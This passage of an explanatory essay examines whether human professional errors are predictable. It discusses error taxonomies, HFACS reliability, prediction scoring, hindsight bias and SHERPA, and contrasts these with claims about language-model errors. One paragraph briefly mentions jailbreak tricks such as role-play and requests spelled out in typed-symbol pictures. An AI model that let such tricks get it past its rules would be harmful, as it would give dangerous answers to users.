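# How well human professional errors are mapped and anticipated

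## The claim that human errors are predictable and AI errors are not

Human error means actions and decisions that go wrong without anyone intending them to. Psychologists and engineers have studied it for most of a century, mostly in fields where one failure can kill, such as aviation, medicine, nuclear power and chemical manufacturing. Employers in these fields limit hours, require checklists and have a second person check the riskiest steps. They do this on the assumption that people who know a job also know, at least roughly, where those doing it will go wrong.

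Some safety authorities treat the predictability of human error as settled. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells companies that "human failure is normal and predictable". It adds that such failure is not random and that its likelihood depends on a finite number of conditions, such as distraction, time pressure, workload and badly designed controls.

The assumption that human errors are predictable has a new use now that organisations give professional work to AI systems, especially large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. One common argument for keeping people in dangerous jobs accepts that a model may err less often than a person, but holds that nobody can predict where its errors will occur.

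### The argument and its concessions

The best-known version of this claim is *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. It makes four observations about human errors. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, so most of us would fail at calculus. Mistakes also cluster, so when someone makes one calculus mistake, we expect more. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They also often admit what they don't know, so someone who is bad at calculus will usually say so when asked a calculus question.

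They argue that language models differ on these points. The models' errors come at seemingly random times and are spread evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A model's wording is just as confident when its answer is absurd. These errors do the most damage in problems with many steps, because a user who has seen a model reason well about profit can't be sure it will still use the concept of money correctly in a later step.

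The two authors concede that some AI errors resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a request can produce very different answers from a model, but survey researchers know that the wording of a poll question does the same to people. Models lean towards familiar answers, such as common place names, much as people judge by whatever comes to mind first. Some models retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle, as people perhaps do. Several ways of getting a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, are tricks that con artists use on people. Others would not fool a person. One research group got dangerous answers by spelling out the request in pictures made of typed symbols.

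Schneier and Sanders appeal to life experience to support their claim that human errors are predictable, and cite no measurements. Their claim about AI errors describes the models of January 2025, and researchers have since tested it on newer ones. A United Nations University (UNU) blog post still restated the argument almost point for point, adding that the old safeguards work because people designed them around the typical ways humans fail.

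### Why a known weak spot is worth having

Predictability matters in practice mainly because an organisation that knows where errors are likely can add staff, add checks or redesign the work to prevent them. Schneier and Sanders give the examples of casinos, which rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes after too long at one task, and hospitals, where staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments after it.

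Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, studied a Dutch university hospital's attempt to design away a weak spot. A machine in the pharmacy packed single doses in barcoded bags, and nurses were supposed to scan the patient and the bag before giving the drug. Errors fell from 19.5% of administrations to 15.8%, and potentially harmful ones from 3.0% to 0.3%. The study had no comparison group, and nurses scanned the patient's barcode only 13.6% of the time, so some of the improvement may have other causes.

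The same reasoning applies to choosing which work to automate. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 insurance claims and get 100 wrong. If all the errors are on claims in a foreign currency, the insurer can send every such claim to a person and automate the rest. If the errors follow no pattern, it must check all 1,000 claims or accept the errors. Both systems are 90% accurate, so their accuracy scores don't show this difference. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software. In their view, if an agent completes nine tasks in ten but nobody can tell which ones it will get wrong, people may still find it helpful as an assistant but should not let it work alone.

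They also hold that failing in expected ways is better than failing rarely but unpredictably. This is too strong as a general rule, because predictability helps only where somebody can act on the prediction. If nobody is available to take over when a failure is expected, a system that fails at random once in a million cases is better than one that fails predictably once in ten.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

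Safety specialists divide human failures by what the person intended, and the taxonomies that investigators use after accidents build on the same division.

A slip is an error in carrying out a correct intention. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, gives the example of a worker who means to tighten a valve but loosens it, or who copies 0.13 as 0.31. A lapse is a forgotten step, as when a doctor forgets to order a patient's medicines. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended. One newly qualified nurse thought that a patient's limit on "when required" doses restarted each calendar day, but she should have counted the hours from the last dose. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually well meant. A nurse working on an unfamiliar ward identified a patient by name alone, though hospital policy also required the date of birth,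 and gave thyroid medicine to the wrong person.

Both nursing cases come from *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* (Keers, Plácido and colleagues, 2018), a study based on interviews with 20 nurses about 26 errors and near misses.

The division matters because the remedies differ. HSE advises that training will not eliminate slips and lapses, which happen in familiar tasks that people do without concentrating, but better design can make them rarer. Training is the main remedy for mistakes. Reducing violations requires finding out why people break the rule, since it may be unworkable.

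The boundaries between slips, lapses and mistakes are less firm than the definitions suggest. NOPSEMA counts a missed step in a procedure as a slip, whereas HSE would call a forgotten step a lapse. In *Integrating patient safety education into early medical education*, a teaching study, only 24% of medical students gave the expected answer, "slip", for a student who records a patient's allergies incorrectly before taking the course, and 61% did after it. The other answers were partly defensible, because whether the wrong entry was a slip or a mistake depends on what the student meant to write, which the chart does not show.

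These types also raise a difficulty for Schneier and Sanders's account of human error. Their calculus example fits an amateur attempting something he doesn't understand. But professionals mostly work well within what they know, and of the 26 cases that Keers and colleagues collected, 16 were slips or lapses and five were mistakes. Someone who slips has not reached the limit of her knowledge, and she cannot say "I don't know" because she thinks at the time that she is doing the right thing.

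### Four things "mapped" can mean

People who say human error is well mapped may be referring to any of four achievements. The differences are easiest to see in the example of a nurse giving a patient a dose of codeine on a busy round.

First, someone may have listed the kinds of error. American hospital pharmacists have a standard list of eight categories, including omission, wrong dose, wrong dosage form and unauthorised drug. From that list, anyone can predict that a nurse might forget a patient's codeine, give too much of it or give another drug. An experienced nurse told Keers and colleagues that she gave co-codamol, which combines codeine with paracetamol, to a man whose prescription had just changed from co-codamol to codeine. The list already included this kind of error, but not how likely it was.

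Measuring the rates requires observers to follow nurses and compare what they give with what the doctor ordered. Jessurun and colleagues put the usual rate at about 10% of administrations, within a range of roughly 5% to 20%. *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Woods and colleagues, 2010) found a clinical error in 25.0% of the 4,271 administrations observed in Sydney. In psychiatric hospitals, according to Keers and colleagues, observed rates range from 3.3% to 48%. Because the rates vary so much, our nurse's hospital would have to measure its own, after first deciding which errors to count. Jessurun and colleagues, for instance, left out doses given at the wrong time.

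Beyond measuring error rates, researchers have studied the conditions that raise them, known as performance shaping factors. In drug rounds, the factor usually suspected is interruption. In Sydney, each interruption was associated with 12.7% more clinical errors, and the estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* supports the link with an experiment in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, where significantly more nurses made errors when the researchers interrupted them.

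A later trial on real wards complicates this. Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, randomly assigned 29 hospital units in France to use the vests or carry on as usual. The error rate was 7.09% with vests and 6.23% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The vests did not clearly reduce interruptions either, so this result does not show that interruptions are harmless. But during the main phase of the trial, errors were only slightly more common in interrupted administrations (6.9%) than in others (6.5%). Workload and experience were not associated with errors either. Good studies therefore disagree about whether even one of the most familiar risk conditions in nursing matters much on the ward.

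None of the evidence so far shows whether this nurse will give this man co-codamol this evening. An average error rate of 10% does not show which doses will be wrong, and an interruption makes an error at most somewhat more likely. The nearest attempt to predict individual errors on a ward may be a dashboard described in a review, *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*. It warned each nurse of her current risk of a near miss, calculated from factors such as hours worked, patient numbers and call lights. Near misses fell during the pilot, but the dashboard did not show which dose was at risk.

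A barcode scanner doesn't need to predict which doses will be wrong, because it checks every dose. Predicting errors in individual cases becomes useful when checking them all would take too much time or money and someone has to choose which ones to check. When HSE calls human failure predictable, it means the kinds of failure and the conditions in which they occur. It is wary even of failure rates, and its list of common pitfalls includes giving a precise probability of failure without data or stated assumptions.

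### How to score a prediction of error

A prediction can be judged only against a record of what happened next. For example, an analyst might flag four steps of a ten-step job as likely to go wrong, and the worker might then get three steps wrong, including two of the flagged ones.

| | Went wrong | Went right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

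The hit rate is the share of actual errors that the analyst predicted, here 2/3. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free steps that she wrongly flagged, here 2/7. Both rates are needed, because flagging all ten steps would give a perfect hit rate but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Flagging four steps at random would average 40% on both, so her rates of 67% and 29% suggest that she knew something about where errors would occur. With only ten steps, however, her result may be luck, since four random picks would include at least two of the three errors one time in three.

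Plain accuracy is a poor substitute. The analyst was right about seven steps out of ten, but someone who wrote "no error" beside every step would have been too. The problem is worse when errors are rare. If 1% of steps go wrong, writing "no error" beside each of 1,000 steps is 99% accurate but finds none of the ten errors. The analyst, at her rates of 2/3 and 2/7, would catch about seven of the ten and raise about 283 false alarms.

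In *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning*, King, Abraham and colleagues (2021) studied 5.8 million hospital drug orders, of which clinicians had cancelled 0.5% as erroneous. When the best model was set so that one flag in ten was correct, twenty times the rate expected from random flagging, it caught only about 20% of the errors.

Hit and false-alarm rates both depend on how readily the predictor raises a flag. To compare predictors without fixing that threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten-step job has three failures and seven successes, which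 make 21 failure-success pairs. The analyst's flags put ten pairs in the right order and two in the wrong order, and leave nine tied. With ties counted as half, her AUROC is 14.5/21, or 0.69. King and colleagues' best model reached 0.797, which is less reassuring given the four errors in five mentioned earlier. They warn that the AUROC can be misleading when errors are rare.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence, comparing average confidence with accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps. A forecaster can have good calibration without a good AUROC, or the reverse. One who gives every step a 1% risk of failure, when 1% of steps fail, has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5.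 One who gives a 90% risk to every step that will fail and an 80% risk to every step that will succeed has an AUROC of 1 but poor calibration, because none of the steps given an 80% risk fail.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, reflects both qualities, and lower is better. It too has to be compared with a baseline. In *Predicting clinically significant medication errors*, Wali, Alqurashi and colleagues (2026) built a model to pick out the serious cases among 6,397 drug errors that staff had already made and reported. By their definition, 3.5% were serious. They take the model's Brier score of 0.029 as a sign of good calibration, but giving every report the same 3.5% risk would score 0.034. The model's ranking is more impressive. Its AUROC was 0.825, and the tenth of reports it rated riskiest contained 62.6% of the serious cases.

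## Sorting errors into types after accidents

Safety specialists drew up most of their lists of errors by collecting accounts of accidents and near misses, grouping similar ones and naming the groups. Such a list helps people foresee errors only if the groups reflect something that will recur and different people would put the same accident in the same group.

### From cockpit levers to habits of mind

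During the Second World War, American B-17, B-25 and P-47 aircraft kept crashing on landing, although the machines worked and the pilots were well trained. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) describes how the military psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found the reason. The controls for the landing gear and for the flaps, the wing surfaces that let an aircraft fly slowly, were nearly identical and sat side by side, and pilots used one straight after the other. They often raised the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. C-47 pilots did not make this mistake, because their controls were further apart and worked differently. Chapanis attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever, and the mix-up almost disappeared.

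After the war Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who worked at the same airfield in Ohio, collected pilots' errors on a larger scale. One of their studies covered 460 errors in using controls, such as operating the wrong one, adjusting the right one badly, forgetting it or being unable to reach it. The newspaper report *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, evidently about the same study, put wrong-control errors at half of the total. Confusing flaps and wheels accounted for one error in eight.

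In their companion study, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), Fitts and Jones examined 270 errors in reading instruments. They accepted only anonymous accounts, in which pilots described in detail an error they had made or watched someone else make, and sorted these into nine categories. The largest category, with 18% of the errors, involved instruments that showed one quantity with several pointers or a revolving dial. In 36 of the accounts, a pilot had misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Reversals made up another 17% of the errors. For example, a pilot might misread which way the aircraft was banking and make the bank worse.

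Fitts and Jones sorted errors by the type of mistake and the equipment involved, so many of their categories pointed to something an engineer could change. They found that the errors were not confined to beginners, and concluded that better instruments should eliminate most of them. But categories tied to equipment may become less useful when the equipment changes. When *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the scheme to cars and computers, the categories for control errors carried over better than those for errors in reading instruments.

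Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how technicians and plant operators think, wanted categories that would apply to any job. He sorted behaviour by how much conscious thought it takes. Skill-based behaviour runs almost automatically, like steering a car. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule of the form "if X, do Y". In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to work out an answer from an understanding of the system.

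The British psychologist James Reason matched types of error to these levels. Slips and lapses occur in skill-based work, while mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason (2008) gives the example of an antibiotic whose dose doctors must adjust for patients with kidney disease. A doctor who uses the wrong formula makes a rule-based mistake, and a junior doctor who doesn't know that the dose needs adjusting makes a knowledge-based one.

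Reason also proposed that errors arise when something needed for the correct action, such as attention, memory or knowledge, is missing and the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and roughly right for the setting. He estimated that about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit. In 1982 a Welsh bus driver took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, killing six people. He usually drove that route in a single-decker, and told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

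This theory allows some predictions. Reason describes a children's game in which the answers to a series of questions are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke. The last question asks for the white of an egg, and most people reply "yolk". Anyone who knows the game can predict who will err, on which question and with what word. But the questioner controls everything that leads up to the error. At work, the theory can suggest which wrong action a distracted person will take, but predicting the error would also require knowing when she will be distracted.

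### The four levels of HFACS

Aviation investigators needed a classification scheme they could apply to whole accidents. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, begin with the common estimate that human error plays a part in 70–80% of aviation accidents. They consider the figure almost useless by itself, like telling patients that they are "sick". They built on Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which treats an accident as the result of failures at several levels of an organisation, ending with the pilot's own act. The model shows these failures as holes in slices of cheese but never specified what they were. Shappell and Wiegmann identified them from more than 300 US naval accidents, then revised the scheme with data from other military and civilian bodies.

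The result, known as HFACS, has four levels. Unsafe acts are what the crew did wrong, divided into errors (skill-based, decision and perceptual) and violations (routine or exceptional). Preconditions include fatigue, illness and poor teamwork. Unsafe supervision includes inadequate guidance and poorly planned crew assignments. Organisational influences are the general workplace climate and decisions about money, staff, equipment and schedules.

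The crash of Air Florida Flight 90 shows how an analyst would use these levels. On 13 January 1982 the Boeing 737 took off from Washington in snow, struck a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had not switched on the engines' anti-ice system and had taken off with snow or ice on the wings. Ice had blocked sensors in the engines, so the gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. During the take-off run the first officer said the engine readings looked wrong, but the captain continued.

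At the level of unsafe acts, taking off with contaminated wings looks like a decision error. Leaving the anti-ice system off is harder to classify, because the cockpit recording doesn't show why the captain answered "off" when the first officer reached that item on the checklist. If he answered from habit, it was a skill-based error. If he thought about it and judged the system unnecessary, it was a decision error. If he knew that the manual required the system to be on, it was a violation.

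An analyst would include the crew's limited experience of flying jets in winter and the poor communication between the two men among the preconditions. Shappell and Wiegmann write that the captain repeatedly rebuffed his colleague.

At the supervisory level, they suggest that the airline may have been wrong to pair a dominant captain with a much less assertive first officer. This entry is conjecture, because they concede that the accident report did not specifically address the pairing. An entry at the organisational level has better support, because the NTSB noted that the airline was growing quickly and promoting pilots to captain sooner than was usual in the industry.

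HFACS therefore makes investigators look beyond the cockpit, which many had failed to do. A Flight Safety Foundation article said that headlines announcing findings of "probable cause" often obscured the root causes of accidents. But a form with a space for supervision also encourages people to find something to put in it. *Exploring the Underlying Causes of Chinese Eastern Star, Korean Sewol, and Thai Phoenix Ferry Accidents*, which applies a maritime version of HFACS, warns that what analysts look for determines what they find.

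### Whether two coders choose the same category

The usual test of a taxonomy is to give several people the same material and compare their codes. Agreement on HFACS codes ranges from good to poor, depending partly on how fine the categories are and how much of the work the researchers have already done for the coders.

*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest test of the main categories. The researchers, who included Shappell and Wiegmann, asked 125 safety professionals who had just completed a two-day HFACS workshop to classify 95 causes from real accidents. They concluded that the system is reliable both between coders and for the same coder on different occasions. The task was easier than an investigation, however, because the researchers had already extracted the causes and had chosen five for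 each of the 19 categories. The coders had to decide only where each cause belonged, not whether it was a cause.

*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), by contrast, found low consensus when air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists coded incidents from military air traffic control.

Critics had also complained that the original categories were too broad to suggest remedies. The US Department of Defense responded by dividing them into 147 narrower codes. Under skill-based errors, for instance, a coder can choose "checklist error" or "breakdown in visual scan". O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested this version on 123 US Navy and Marine Corps aviators who were training as safety officers and had practised using it for two hours. Fifty-eight coded an aeroplane accident and 65 coded a helicopter accident.

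O'Connor measured agreement on each code with an index that is 0 when answers are random and 1 when everyone agrees. For a yes-or-no choice, the index is (2*p* − 1)², apart from a small correction for sample size, where *p* is the share of coders who chose the code. He counted 0.6 or more as substantial agreement, which requires about 89% of coders to give the same answer. Seven codes for the aeroplane accident and ten for the helicopter accident were each chosen by at least half of the coders, but none of the 17 reached 0.6. The closest was "command oversight inadequate", which 87.7% of coders chose for the helicopter accident.

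This threshold is strict, and a code chosen by 87.7% of coders misses it despite the high agreement. But for the aeroplane accident, only 77.6% of coders chose the most popular code, "breakdown in visual scan". The coders agreed much more about which codes did not apply. Of the codes that most of them rejected, 72% reached the threshold for the aeroplane accident and 88% for the helicopter accident. This agreement is less useful, since most of the 147 codes will be irrelevant to any one accident.

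O'Connor also had two experts agree on a reference answer of 47 codes across the two accidents. The aviators agreed with the experts significantly more often than chance on 15 of these codes and significantly less often than chance on 17. For example, the experts judged that fatigue had contributed to the helicopter accident, but only 32.8% of the aviators did.

A later study, *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* by O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, reported a better overall figure for agreement. In it, 22 military officers coded an interview with someone who had been involved in a dangerous incident. Their mean kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. But the study used only one incident, and here too the officers agreed strongly about the factors that had played no part.

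This kind of disagreement matters most when someone counts the codes. Suppose a navy had 30 accidents a year like the helicopter one. Coders who shared the experts' view would record 30 cases of fatigue, while coders like the aviators would record about ten. If the navy replaced one group with the other, its statistics would show fatigue tripling or falling by two-thirds, even though the accidents hadn't changed. Random disagreement distorts the totals less, but it makes real differences between squadrons or years harder to see.

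Published figures often omit disagreements between coders, because the coders resolve them before the errors are counted. In *A novel framework for human factors analysis and classification system*, two experts independently coded 180 reports on medical errors and then discussed every discrepancy until they agreed. This may well produce better codes, but it does not show whether another pair of experts would have reached the same ones.

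### The objection that "human error" is a verdict

David Woods, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety in complex systems, make a more basic objection. They argue that "human error" is a judgement people make about an action once they know how it turned out, so it cannot explain the outcome. What people do usually makes sense to them at the time, given what they know and what they are trying to achieve. An investigator who stops at calling the action an error doesn't find out why it made sense.

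In their account of HFACS, Shappell and Wiegmann describe a pilot flying home after a week away who meets a line of thunderstorms. He can fly round them, land elsewhere or try to get through quickly. If he goes through and crashes, an analyst will record a decision error, but if he lands safely, the same choice will go unrecorded because there is no accident to analyse.

Knowing the outcome also changes how likely it seems to have been. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how probable each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about a third, while those told that the British had won put it at well over half. Groups told of other outcomes mostly gave a higher probability to the one they had heard. In a further experiment,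 Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still affected their answers.

This effect is called hindsight bias. An accident investigator, like the people who had heard who won, already knows the outcome. The clues that pointed to the crash stand out, and the crew's failure to act on them looks careless. Experts who look for biases in other doctors' diagnoses have the same difficulty.

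The objection applies much more strongly to mistakes than to slips. People have to judge whether flying through a storm was a bad plan, and the result sways their judgement. But a pilot who raises the wheels when he meant to raise the flaps has made an error by his own standard, whatever happens next, and he may notice it before any harm is done. It would be odd to say that his error existed only in hindsight, although hindsight may well affect how much he is blamed.

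Defenders of error categories reply that the categories are useful guides to training and design, whatever their philosophical status. According to *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management*, correcting a condition at any level of HFACS should in theory break the chain that leads to an accident. Methods such as SHERPA and HET also use lists of error types to predict errors, by checking each step of a planned task against them. The wartime work on flap and wheel controls shows that sorting errors can lead directly to a fix.

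That example supports the defenders, but only up to a point. Chapanis could fix the levers because he knew exactly which controls pilots were confusing. He would have learned very little from a heading as broad as "skill-based error". The Department of Defense narrowed its codes to get closer to that level of detail, and its coders then struggled to agree on them. Fitts and Jones had also anticipated much of the critics' case. They put "pilot error" in quotation marks in the title of their report, and traced many of the accidents usually blamed on pilots to the design and position of equipment.

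### Why 94% of crashes is not a measure of understanding

The best-known statistic built on error codes is the claim that human error causes about 94% of road crashes. Officials and companies have often repeated it, sometimes adding that self-driving cars could prevent those crashes. In 2022 NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called on the US transport department to stop using the figure.

Investigators for a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration survey examined 5,470 American crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash they recorded one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the collision unavoidable, which was usually the last link in the causal chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, and to the vehicle, the surroundings or an unknown factor in about 2% each. The agency stated that the critical reason was not meant to identify the cause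 of the crash or assign fault.

A driver is nearly always the last link in the chain of causes, because a driver is nearly always in control just before a collision. If a badly designed junction hides oncoming traffic and someone pulls out in front of a lorry, the investigator can record that the driver failed to see it, even though a better junction might have prevented the crash. In HFACS terms, the survey's headline figure covers the unsafe act and leaves out the levels above it.

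The figure also does not show that anyone understands drivers' errors. About 41% of the driver-related reasons were recognition failures, such as inattention, and 33% were decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions. These broad labels do not show how often drivers look away without crashing, or what is different about the times they crash.

Turning counts of errors into rates requires data on exposure, meaning how often people were in a position to make the error. Suppose crash records show that tired drivers are involved in 20 of every 100 crashes. The same records would mean that tired drivers crash at the same rate as other drivers if they do 20% of all driving, but at nearly five times the rate if they do only 5%.

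Fitts and Jones's percentages have the same limitation. Misread altimeters made up 13% of the instrument errors that pilots chose to describe, but this doesn't show how often pilots misread altimeters. *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1949) presents collecting such accounts as a way to identify problems for later experiments. Even the ranking of error types may depend on how people gather the cases. Reason says that omissions are the most common type, and argues that this is to be expected because a step can drop out at any stage from planning an action to checking it. Yet forgetting made up less than a fifth of the control errors that pilots described after the war. The categories are not quite the same, but people may also be less likely to notice, and so to report, something they forgot to do.

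Records of past errors can be more useful for predicting where errors will happen than who will make them. Reason cites British studies of trains passing signals at danger, which found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases. A railway can therefore move a badly placed signal without knowing which driver would have missed it next. Shappell and Wiegmann describe exceptional violations of rules as particularly difficult to predict, since they are out of character for the people who commit them.

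Slips remain hard to predict too, even when a company is watching for them. Pilots still mix up the flaps and the landing gear. AIN (2026), an aviation news publication, describes a first officer who raised the flaps instead of the landing gear after take-off in 2018. By 2024 one British airline had reviewed this kind of "action slip", and it sent its pilots a notice to pause before moving a control.

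Four days later, one of its Boeing 777s was accelerating along a runway at Gatwick with 347 people on board. An automatic voice called out the speed after which it is too late to decide to stop. The co-pilot should have taken his hand off the thrust levers but pulled them back instead. He said at once that he had made an error, pushed the levers forward again and then abandoned the take-off. The aircraft stopped on the runway with its brakes on fire, and nobody was hurt.

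Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch looked for a cause of the slip. According to its report, *Boeing 777-236, G-VIIT* (2025), the co-pilot had 2,700 hours on the type and said he was well rested. He had not recently changed seats or aircraft, or practised landings or abandoned take-offs in a simulator. He had just returned from two weeks without flying. The report recommends that pilots mentally rehearse routine tasks after a break, but it does not say that the break caused the slip. Reason's theory offers a partial explanation, since pulling the levers back is a familiar action from every landing. But taking his hand away was just as familiar from every take-off, so the theory gave no grounds to expect the slip on this take-off.

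## Listing possible errors before a task is done

Investigators built the HFACS categories from past accidents. In human error identification, an analyst lists the errors people could make at each step of a task before the task is done. The equipment may exist only as a drawing.

Aircraft makers need such lists because regulators require a flight deck to help pilots manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service. Simulator trials are not enough to find these errors. According to *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), guidance from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a rare error may never appear in a trial, and a trial set up to provoke it may put the pilot on guard.

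### SHERPA, step by step

David Embrey presented the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) in 1986. It came out of work on nuclear and petrochemical plants. *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck* (Harris, Stanton and colleagues, 2005) applied it to an airliner landing on autopilot.

The analyst first breaks the job into goals, smaller goals and single operations. For example, the goal "prepare the aircraft for landing" includes the smaller goal "reduce airspeed to 190 knots", which consists of checking the current airspeed and turning a knob until the display reads 190. She then puts each operation into one of five classes. Each class has its own list of error modes, or ways an operation can go wrong, with 24 modes in all.

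| Class | Example | Error modes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Turning a knob | Too long or short; mistimed; wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right movement on wrong object; wrong operation on right object; wrong operation on wrong object; omitted; incomplete |
| Retrieval | Reading a figure from a screen | Nothing obtained; wrong information; incomplete |
| Checking | Making a check that the procedure requires | Omitted; incomplete; mistimed; right check on wrong object; wrong check on right object; wrong check on wrong object |
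| Selection | Choosing between two options | Omitted; wrong choice |
| Communication | Talking to a controller | Nothing communicated; wrong information; incomplete |

For each operation, the analyst picks the error modes in its class that she thinks are credible. SHERPA has no formula for credibility, so this depends on her judgement and how well she knows the job. She describes each credible error and its consequence, and notes whether the person could correct it at a later step. She then rates its likelihood as low (hardly ever occurs), medium (has occurred once or twice) or high (occurs frequently), rates its criticality on a similar three-point scale, and suggests remedies.

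Turning the speed knob is an action, so ten modes apply. Harris and colleagues give these two entries for it:

| | Turns the speed knob the wrong way | Dials the speed on the heading knob |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The aircraft speeds up instead of slowing down | The autopilot takes the speed figure as a new course, and the aircraft leaves its descent path |
| Recovery | At the airspeed check | Immediate |
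| Likelihood | Medium | Medium |
| Criticality | Medium | High |
| Remedies | Clearer labels; a sound that signals an increase or decrease | Clearer labels; more space between the controls |

The heading-knob error is the same kind of slip as the wartime confusion of flap and wheel controls, but an analyst can list it as a possible error before anyone has an accident.

### Eight engineers and 46 pilots

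To test whether such predictions come true, Harris and colleagues trained eight engineering graduates with no expertise in human factors or aviation. The graduates received a breakdown of a landing at New Orleans, the list of error modes, photographs of the controls and a demonstration on Microsoft Flight Simulator. They predicted the pilots' errors twice, four weeks apart.

The researchers also sent a questionnaire to pilots who flew the same type of aircraft for three British airlines. The 46 who replied reported 57 types of error. The eight engineers' pooled predictions included 52 of these and only four errors that the pilots did not report.

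The researchers scored the predictions with a sensitivity index, which averages the hit rate and the share of non-errors that the analyst correctly left unflagged. Flagging at random scores about 0.5, so only a higher score indicates skill. The analyst in the earlier ten-step example would score 0.69.

Harris and colleagues report a pooled score of about 0.9 and an individual score of about 0.6, though the individual results they list average 0.68 on the first attempt and 0.71 on the second. A single engineer using SHERPA therefore did about as well as our imaginary analyst. On the first attempt, the eight engineers made a total of 476 correct predictions and 419 false alarms, and each found a little over half of the errors on average. Their first and second attempts correlated at about 0.7, which the researchers call moderate.

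The pooled score's rise to 0.9 doesn't measure what pooling adds, because the pooled and individual results were counted differently. Each engineer made between 27 and 116 false alarms per attempt. If an error counts as predicted whenever anyone predicts it, adding people can add false alarms but never remove them, so the pooled total of four false alarms must come from a coarser count. The pooled result also covers only 240 possible errors, of which 57 were real, whereas most of the individual results cover 373, of which 104 were real.

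The number of errors an analyst catches depends heavily on how willing he is to list possible ones, as one engineer's results show. On his first attempt he scored 62 hits and 76 false alarms. On his second he scored 98 hits and missed only six errors, but his false alarms rose to 116. His sensitivity score rose from 0.66 to 0.76. Harris and colleagues consider this trade-off perfectly acceptable in a safety-critical industry, where finding the errors is what matters. Their argument is fair if each false alarm takes up a few minutes in a design meeting, but weaker if each leads to another guard, warning or checklist item.

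### What the pilots were asked

The questionnaire was a generous test of the predicted errors because it asked pilots to answer yes or no to whether they had ever made each error, and whether they knew of a colleague who had, rather than to report what went wrong on one particular landing. The 46 respondents averaged 1,185 hours on the aircraft, or about 54,500 hours in total, not counting their colleagues' experience. Over that much flying, most of the slips possible on a control panel will have happened to somebody.

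The scoring also gave common and rare errors equal weight. Thirty-six of the 46 pilots said they had turned the heading knob when they meant to turn the speed knob. None admitted moving the flap lever instead of the speed brake, and only three knew of someone who had. Asking pilots whether they had ever made an error favours the predictions, but they may not have noticed or remembered some of their errors, so a few of the "false alarms" may have been correct predictions.

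The engineers' predictions and the questionnaire they were compared with were also not fully independent, because Harris and colleagues drew up much of the questionnaire from the same breakdown of the landing that they gave the engineers. If the breakdown left out an operation, the engineers would not have considered it and the questionnaire might not have mentioned it either. The researchers reduced this risk by riding along on flights, interviewing pilots and leaving space on the form for errors it did not list.

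The landing was also routine, with no failures or changes of plan. The engineers' score therefore doesn't show how well they would have predicted errors during an engine fire or a late change of runway.

Even a perfect score would not have predicted when each error would occur. SHERPA produced the entry "dials the speed on the heading knob", and the survey confirmed that most pilots had done it at some point. Neither shows whether a given pilot has done it once or fifty times, or on which approach he will do it next. The likelihood ratings don't show this either. In the published example, turning the speed knob the wrong way and turning the heading knob instead are both rated "medium", but twice as many pilots had made the second error.

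### Predictions checked by watching people

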